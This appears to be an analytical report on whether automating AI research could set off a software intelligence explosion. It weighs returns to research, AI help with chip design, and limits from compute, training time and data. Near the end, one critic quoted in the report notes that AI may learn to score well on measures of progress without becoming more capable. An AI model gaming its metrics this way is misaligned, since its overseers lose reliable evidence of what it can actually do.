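Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough.

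Suppose AI can do half of the tasks instantly and at no cost. People can then spend all their time on the other half. If every task is equally necessary, output at most doubles. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. He sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily this works, at 0.61, so output can rise about sixfold. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold without substitution and about 370-fold with it.

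Improving only capability also fails, because AI that can do more kinds of work but runs no more efficiently has to spread the same amount of labour over more tasks while the research gets harder.

The efficiency condition is the familiar one, that r must exceed one, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 barely meets it. For capability, he had to estimate how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking:

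1. METR's task time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year.
2. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software, since growth from larger training runs would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. That leaves about 1.3 doublings a year.
3. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work.
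4. At those rates, each doubling of research effort divides the human share by about 2.5. That raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold, when a doubling would have been enough.

Tadepalli expresses this result as capability returns, which must also exceed one. The estimate of 3.45 is well above that, but the evidence for it is thin. It depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so they may be easier to automate than real research of the same length.

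To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share, so the 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The simulations are better evidence about which condition is harder to meet. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of them. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

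The model could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could make an explosion look too easy. But it also assumes that humans keep some tasks at every level of technology. If AI could do all of them, the capability condition would no longer matter, and an r above one would be enough for an explosion. The model also counts AI that chooses experiments better than any human only as more efficient, and the cost of reaching a fixed test score may not capture that improvement.

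### A threshold for today's models

Tadepalli asks whether past trends, if they continue, would eventually sustain an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, instead estimates whether AI already helps research enough to do so. The paper measures AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and calculates how much each extra point would have to add to research effort:

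1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. Among existing models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. When r is 1, a doubling of efficiency must also double research effort to keep progress from slowing. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, which means about 15 per cent for each point.

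The paper expresses this threshold as 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 had raised Anthropic's research effort by more than 15 per cent, the company would have passed the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with a reported uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is only 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about four. To reach 15 per cent per point, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold.

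Even the 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from staff judging their own work. Research effort would also increase by less than staff speed if experiments need more computing power too.

But the threshold is as uncertain as r. If r for language models is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent per point, and a true fourfold uplift would pass it. The threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent, because r is below 1 if total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

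An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The paper accepts that the benefit per point has probably been rising and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration, because AI may help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45 per cent, but another tenfold improvement saves less than 5 per cent of the original cost. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some software also has little room to improve. For example, a program that already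 uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, because it is easy to check whether software runs faster but may take months to tell whether a new line of research is worthwhile. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve at an accelerating rate while broader scientific ability kept improving at its old pace.

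### The missing data

AI companies have most of the information that would narrow these estimates. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. The two papers point to several kinds of data that companies could publish or collect:

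- The compute that went into training each model since 2024, including post-training. Outsiders could use it to calculate how fast algorithms are improving.
- Measurements of the same improvements in small and large models. These would show how much progress could continue without more chips.
- The number of researchers, separate from other staff, and the shares of research spending that go to salaries, experiments and running AI workers. There are no public figures for the share that goes to AI workers.
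- A full list of research tasks and how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated them, but has published only the totals. The full list could replace Tadepalli's estimate from METR's tasks.
- Randomised trials in which some research teams get a newer model and others keep the old one. The difference in their output would show how much research effort each ECI point adds.

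Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to learn how well one replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

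## Estimating what AI adds to chip design and production

A software intelligence explosion runs on a fixed stock of chips, but automated researchers could also design better chips and help make more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops. Chip technology includes both designing a chip and developing the process that makes it, which have very different delays.

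| What improves | Who did the work in 2023 | Delay before working machines improve | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Thousands to tens of thousands of AI researchers | Almost none | The best software that existing chips can run |
| Chip design | Low tens of thousands of people at Nvidia | A few months for the first chips, longer to replace old ones | What current factories can make |
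| Manufacturing technology | More than 70,000 people at TSMC, plus ASML and other suppliers | Years, if it needs new machines or factories | Physics |
| Number of chips | The same manufacturers and suppliers | Years for a new factory | Money, materials and energy |

The staff figures and the estimate of a few months for a new design come from Shulman's 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Nvidia sends its design files to TSMC, which makes the chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon.

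Nvidia employs only a small part of the world's chip designers. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article from the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, puts the labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion a year. At $200,000 per engineer, that would pay for 400,000 people, though many of them work on chips unrelated to AI.

### Why software comes first

Shulman expected AI companies to use their automated researchers where they would gain the most, starting with improvements that work on the machines they already have. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and buys 10 more each month. If its researchers double the efficiency of its software, it immediately has the equivalent of 200 units. If they instead design a chip that is twice as fast but takes a year to reach the data centre, the company gains nothing in the first year. Each month's purchase then adds 20 units instead of 10, so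 after two years the company has 460 units instead of 340. That is a gain of 35 per cent, whereas the better software would have doubled the total throughout.

This advantage is smaller when most chips are new. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If that continues, a design that doubles the speed of every new chip would make the total about 70 per cent higher, a year after the first deliveries, than it would otherwise have been. Software improvements would still take effect sooner, because the company has to wait for the new chips to be delivered.

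### Google's AlphaChip and the challenge to it

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. The paper comes from Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design. Verification, or checking the design for errors before manufacture, often takes more than half of the money because nobody can patch a faulty circuit afterwards. In those cases, if AI did everything except verification for free, the cost would fall by less than half.

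AI has its longest record in layout, or deciding where each part of a circuit goes. Google's AlphaChip places large blocks, such as memories, on a grid one at a time and learns from a score for the finished layout. It first trains on blocks from earlier chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours instead of weeks or months, and that Google has used them in three generations of its AI chip, the TPU. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics by AlphaChip's creators, the system designed more of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin with each generation.

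Outside researchers have disputed that AlphaChip is better than older methods. Its creators objected that an early test had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power and relied on outdated manufacturing technology. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since repeated the test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, using Google's pre-trained model, twice the suggested amount of training and more modern circuits. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

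On a processor design that Google had released, AlphaChip took 55 hours with eight graphics chips and 576 processor threads. Simulated annealing took 11 hours with 80 threads and got a slightly better score. AlphaChip scored slightly better on one of the largest designs, but took 90 hours, compared with 11 for simulated annealing. The score barely correlated with the timing of the finished circuit, which determines how fast a chip can run. Cheng and colleagues concluded that simulated annealing and human experts still do better overall.

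They also noted that Google's data and code were not fully available as of November 2025. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the community had been unable to verify Google's claims.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work in real products. But Google compares them with its own engineers' layouts, so they may be no better than what a good conventional program would produce. Layout is also only one step in producing a chip. If it takes three months of a two-year project and AI makes it instant, the project takes an eighth less time.

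### From single circuits to whole chips

Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to write and test variations of a program. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, report that it simplified the code for a single arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip. They surveyed the field and found that researchers have seldom tested language models on designs for AI chips.

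Agents have recently begun to design whole processors. Verkor gave its agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. It aimed for a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and reached 1.48 GHz. Verkor estimates that the processor would perform about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying models had been trained on similar open-source designs, but Krishna and colleagues dismiss this objection.

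Verkor's next test is harder to explain that way. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a method that lets language models use less memory. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their agent designed an accelerator for it in 80 hours, although they knew of no existing hardware for the method. The agent laid out the circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Because simulation is slow and Verkor had few servers for it, the agent could test the complete design only on passages of 64 tokens. Real use involves thousands, so the tests could have missed errors that appear only in longer passages.

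Other start-ups report similar speed. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. Redwood also runs on an FPGA. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes an agent-designed processor called Frostbite with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on programs that AI had not tuned. Those figures come from tests before manufacture.

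The evidence closest to commercial production comes from Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had developed the chip with the chip company Broadcom in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. The nine months end at tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Huxiu gives 18 to 24 months as the normal design cycle. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported that Jalapeño had higher efficiency and throughput than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

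It is hard to tell how much time AI saved, because the companies disclosed few details (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). Other factors may also have shortened the design work: Broadcom has long experience with custom chips, and a chip that only runs language models needs to support fewer tasks than a general one. The delay after design is clearer. *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says that early chips were running in the laboratory in June but that the companies planned to start deploying them at the end of the year. Even if AI had designed Jalapeño instantly, the chip would have taken more than six months to reach data centres.

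Current models also struggle with some of the practical work. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models from the first half of 2026 on 353 tasks in physical chip design. They were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with the industry's software tools. Training them is difficult because, as Huxiu points out, chip companies keep most real designs private.

Investors are betting that AI companies will overcome this. Huxiu reports a $4 billion valuation for Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up by AlphaChip's creators. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model it trained from scratch to power its chip-design platform. Ricursive says it aims to improve the model, the software and the hardware together, which would join the first two of Davidson's loops within one company.

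### Better factories and more of them

Shulman imagined replacing the 10,000 or more people who design Nvidia's chips with the equivalent of a million designers. They would quickly find most of the improvements possible with TSMC's existing manufacturing processes. After that, better chips would require a new process, and making many more chips would require new factories.

Patel said a factory takes about a decade to build. Shulman agreed that building one can take a long time, but thought that companies would make unprecedented efforts to build faster if chips became valuable enough. Earnings from chips that do engineers' work could pay for faster construction.

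He also expected AI to increase the supply of physical labour, first by letting people without training do skilled construction work while an AI watched through a headset and told them what to do, and later through robots. The robot industry makes only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, but car makers produce more than 60 million cars, which together weigh about as much as a billion human-sized robots. A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would pay for itself in months. Robots could then build more factories, including ones that make robots and chips.

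The comparison with cars probably makes chip production look too easy. American industry switched from civilian to military goods within several years during the Second World War, but many companies already knew how to make those goods. ASML's machines have thousands of parts, some of which only one supplier in the world makes. More workers could put up a chip factory quickly, but they would still have to wait for the machines. Production is therefore likely to be the slowest of the three loops, at least until AI can also speed up those suppliers.

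### If chips stop improving

Patel asked whether an intelligence explosion could happen if hardware progress stopped. Shulman answered that even if chips stopped improving, manufacturers could still make them much more cheaply.

Today a chip factory earns most of its profit in the few years when its chips are among the best. That profit has to cover the factory and the research behind the chips. If chips stopped improving, a factory could make the same leading chip for decades, and the research cost per chip would fall almost to nothing. If production were 10 or 100 times as large, ASML's suppliers could also mass-produce parts they now make in tiny numbers.

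Electricity would not get cheaper in the same way. In 2023 Shulman put it at somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent of the cost of computing and rising. He thought that cheaper hardware might reduce the total cost by another order of magnitude before energy became the main limit. An example with round numbers shows where that limit comes from:

1. A chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and draws 1 kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $2,800 of electricity, for a total of $32,800.
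2. If mass production cuts the price to $3,000, the total falls to $5,800. Computing becomes almost six times cheaper, and electricity is now about half of the cost.
3. If the chip were free, computing would be about 12 times cheaper than at the start. Any further saving would have to come from cheaper electricity.

The amount of electricity matters as well as its price. If factories made a billion such chips a year, about 100 times the lower end of Shulman's production figure, each year's output would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now uses. Long production runs could therefore make chips plentiful only as fast as power stations were built to run them.

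### The error from leaving hardware out

In March 2025 Davidson estimated that the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and could compress as many as ten, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, three years of progress is about three orders of magnitude. The world's AI computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude in a normal year, and few AI-designed chips could arrive in time to change that. A forecast that covers only the first year of an intelligence explosion can therefore ignore hardware feedback with little loss of accuracy.

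Looking only at software causes a larger error if software alone can't keep progress accelerating. When AI researchers work on both software and chips, the returns to research effort add up, because doubling either one doubles the work the researchers can do. The estimate from chess programs gave an r of 0.83 for software, below the threshold of one needed for acceleration. Shulman's historical figure for chips was 4.8. Even if that has since fallen to 0.5, the sum is 1.33, which is above the threshold. A forecaster who ignored chips would conclude that progress must slow down, when it could accelerate through hardware over a longer period.

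How long that takes depends mostly on the delays. The table below starts from the current pace, with chip performance per dollar doubling every 20 months. It assumes that AI does all the research, that each doubling takes 16 per cent more effort than the last, as in Shulman's data, and that every doubling reaches all the chips running AI researchers.

| Shortest possible time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
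|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 years |
| 6 months | 7 years |
| 12 months | 11 years |
| No feedback, steady 20 months | 17 years |

If each doubling takes at least a year, leaving out the feedback makes the forecast about six years too long. If the need for new factories and machines means every doubling takes at least 20 months, leaving it out makes no difference, however many AI researchers there are. Chips may also reach physical limits before the tenth doubling. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, and hardware feedback could produce this kind of growth. Even with year-long cycles, progress can accelerate if successive cycles bring twofold, fourfold and eightfold gains.

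Hardware feedback has much less effect on the date when AI first automates research. Most chips that will be running in the next year or two are already in design or production. The measured growth in chip performance also includes any help AI has given their designers so far, so a forecaster who extends that growth and then adds an extra gain for AlphaChip or Jalapeño counts the same improvement twice.

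## Testing whether experiments, training time or data hold research back

An explosion in AI progress from software alone would require automated researchers to keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. The strongest objection to this scenario is that research also needs experiments, which run on chips, and replacing people with AI doesn't add more chips.

Tom Davidson describes the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can't tell by thought alone which machine learning ideas will work, so they have to test them. Automated researchers would waste less compute on badly planned tests, but there is a limit to how much they could save this way. Past that limit, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each one takes more experiments.

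How much limited compute holds research back depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour. The elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). Suppose all three quantities equal 1 today, and AI then raises labour to 100 while compute stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. The bracket equals ½ + ½ × 1/100 = 0.505, and the pace is 1 / 0.505, or 1.98. If the elasticity is one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and the pace is 10.

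| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | About 30 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is near zero, extra researchers are almost useless because they have no compute to run their experiments on. At any value below one, progress has a ceiling that adding researchers can't raise, but doubling the compute doubles it.

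Estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI once used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that an explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

Limited compute can slow research even if it doesn't impose a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and the elasticity is one, 100 times the labour makes progress only 4.6 times as fast. The returns to research effort, r, also fall to a third of their value, which takes their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold for acceleration. Compute's share used to be smaller. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023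 that DeepMind had spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments until fairly recently.

### What AI companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute. If the relative price of compute halves, the elasticity is two if companies then use four times as much compute per researcher, and zero if they use the same amount per researcher as before.

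The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

Whitfill and Wu analysed these data in two ways. The first treats all research compute alike. The second counts how many experiments a company has enough compute to do at close to the size of its largest training run. If the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment a tenth of its size also needs ten times as much compute.

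| Data used | Elasticity, plain compute | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two methods give different results because compute became much cheaper, but training runs grew even faster than its price fell. Compute became cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies bought far more of it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to a researcher, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they had no substitute for these experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

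The estimate near zero has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The one-third figure is also in doubt, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

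The high estimate is also uncertain. Adding the size of the largest training run to the calculation should have left the elasticity at about 2.58 if that size didn't matter, but the elasticity changed. One reasonable change to the price data also lowers the estimate to 0.89, below the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu's study does more to raise the question of whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs than to answer it. If they must, its result makes an explosion from software alone very unlikely, because such an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, even with a fixed number of researchers. If small experiments are enough, compute may not be much of an obstacle.

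### Getting more from each experiment

Small experiments can replace large ones if their results carry over to larger scales. A company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest can do a thousand of them with the compute that the largest would use. GovAI notes that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving raises the limit on progress once, without changing the conditions for an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating past that limit, AI would have to learn from smaller and smaller runs relative to the largest.

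Better researchers also choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. The economic estimates cover only the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but even half that speedup would matter.

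When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability. A sceptic could object that the frontier advances at the same rate, so the number of experiments near it stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

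This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate limit, because the number of researchers also grew in those years and some of the measured progress came from the larger training runs.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. He expects the exact value to matter little until AI has multiplied research labour about 100,000 times, but in his formula it makes a difference sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times as fast at 0.83 and 316 times as fast at 1. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year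 without more hardware.

### Methods that pay off only in large models

Small experiments are least reliable for methods whose advantage grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to two such methods. One was the Chinchilla law, which corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The earlier rule was nearly right for the small models its creators had tested but became more wasteful as models grew, an error that came partly from relying on small experiments. Automated researchers with little compute could make the same kind of mistake.

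Experimenters can catch some of these effects by running a method at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's advantage over older networks grow with model size, even though none of their models had more than 30 million parameters. But a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep making its training runs larger, so even if it finds such a method, the method's advantage stops growing.

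This may be the limit most likely to prevent an explosion from software alone. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Gundlach's results imply that algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the frontier but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. Measured in doublings, the slower rate is a little under half the faster one. Davidson uses a similar figure in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), although he is otherwise optimistic about overcoming these limits. If progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also be halved, and he accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r would fall from 1.89 to 0.95.

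### The time it takes to train a model

Training a new model from scratch can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, AI could produce a better successor at most four times a year, however quickly the researchers worked. This limit would rule out the most extreme forecasts, in which the time per cycle shrinks towards zero.

Four cycles a year could still bring very fast progress. If researchers made training ten times as efficient during each run, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in a year, compared with about tenfold a year recently. Companies can also shorten the runs. With methods 100 times as efficient, a nine-day run would provide ten times the effective compute of an old 90-day run, though a full 90 days with the new methods would provide 100 times as much and produce a better model.

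Many improvements don't require a new model. Companies can make an existing one cheaper to run or improve it repeatedly through post-training. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that workarounds for long training runs and expensive experiments could still allow a runaway feedback loop, though GovAI finds no direct evidence of how much these workarounds can achieve. Training time therefore seems more likely to slow such a feedback loop than to prevent it.

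### Running out of data

Larger training runs have used ever more text, and GovAI expects that after 2028 new text won't appear on the internet fast enough for AI to keep improving even at its present pace. Davidson replies that software progress, by definition, means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so an explosion driven by software doesn't need ever more text, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

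Data quality is a harder problem. AI companies have improved it by filtering internet data, paying experts to demonstrate their work and building exercises from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by reasoning at length about each one.

Davidson expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion, so that progress still accelerates. In Shulman's example, each doubling of software efficiency takes 65 per cent as long as the one before, and the series takes 23 months. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, the series would take 34 months, but the doublings would still get shorter.

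That conclusion depends on the slowdown being the same at every doubling. If better data became harder to make with each doubling, and the slowdown grew by more than about 54 per cent each time, the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured whether the slowdown grows, because little of today's training data is better than the best human work.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) finds that public training datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields. Automated researchers could presumably do it too, which is another reason for optimism. However, the study covers only the period when there was still plenty of good human writing to select from.

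AI could also have trouble learning the methods it invents. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. A new method would have little written about it beyond the original write-up, and current models learn poorly from so few examples. AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods might fall behind them on new ones until it had generated enough varied examples. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects companies to deal with it once, by developing models that learn from less data. He would be surprised if all these data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

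He thinks data could cause a longer delay before the explosion begins. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste. If skills learned on one task carry over poorly to others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build exercises for every part of the job.

Data matters more for forecasts of AI that can do nearly every job. An AI researcher can often test a change within hours, but a biologist may have to wait for slow and noisy experiments. Davidson expects AI to eventually learn as efficiently as people do, and a thousand people could then provide more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. Their employers might refuse to share the recordings, and critics argue that the relevant data doesn't exist for most work.

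### Work that still needs people

Shulman's argument applies even if AI can do only part of a researcher's job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the tasks AI can do would be so cheap that companies would do them "in extreme profusion". A researcher who could check ten variations of an idea might check thousands. Davidson estimates that when AI alone could do as much research as people alone, the two together might do ten times as much as either alone, because each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

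The benefit depends on how much the remaining tasks slow the rest. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress can accelerate even though people always do some of the tasks. GovAI cites a similar result for software and hardware together, but found no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will matter.

Debugging may be one of the things that hold research back. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. By contrast, recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

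Coming up with the important ideas may be even harder. In 2023 Patel worried that progress depends on a few exceptional researchers, but by November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence and the ability to connect known ideas. His example is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism.

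Patel also sees mathematics as a preview. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although Toby Ord finds very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research because companies mainly want methods that work and have needed little new theory.

The Transformer is weaker evidence than he suggests. A researcher in 2015 had to choose among a huge number of combinations of known ideas, even though the right one is easy to see in hindsight. If each serious test is expensive, the ability to choose well is very valuable. The survey of eight researchers also implies that the best people contribute far more than typical ones. But once AI matches the best researchers, a company can run many copies of it, so dependence on exceptional people could delay an explosion and then make it faster.

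Another critic told Patel that someone still has to define what counts as progress, and that AI may learn to score well without becoming more capable. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would help AI compare methods, but not decide which ones to try.

### Naam's sceptical case

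In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that on the best current data this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far. In his view, companies need exponentially more resources to maintain today's pace, and may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

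Naam uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the paper's own estimate is much closer to the threshold than Naam's. The paper estimates that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 9 per cent to research effort, against a threshold of 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which the paper spreads over 16 points to get the 9 per cent.

The loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak if the true gain over those 16 points were only about 1.25- to 1.6-fold. That is quite possible, since the staff were judging their own work. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic would leave the loop about four times too weak.

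Naam's case is therefore good evidence that a self-sustaining explosion had not begun by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the data come from a period when people still did much of the research. The loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and it appears to have strengthened recently. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

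Lambert (2026) likewise argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. But he expected coding assistants to help bring a year or more of rapid progress.

### Observations that would reveal a binding limit

Each of these limits would leave different signs in the records of an AI company:

| Limit | Sign that it is binding |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | As AI labour gets cheaper, experiments take a growing share of research spending and progress barely speeds up |
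| Methods that need scale | With training compute held fixed, ability improves much faster at large budgets than at small ones |
| Training time | Nearly all gains arrive with newly trained models, and few come from improving existing ones |
| Data quality | Progress slows in the skills where AI has passed the best human examples, but continues elsewhere |
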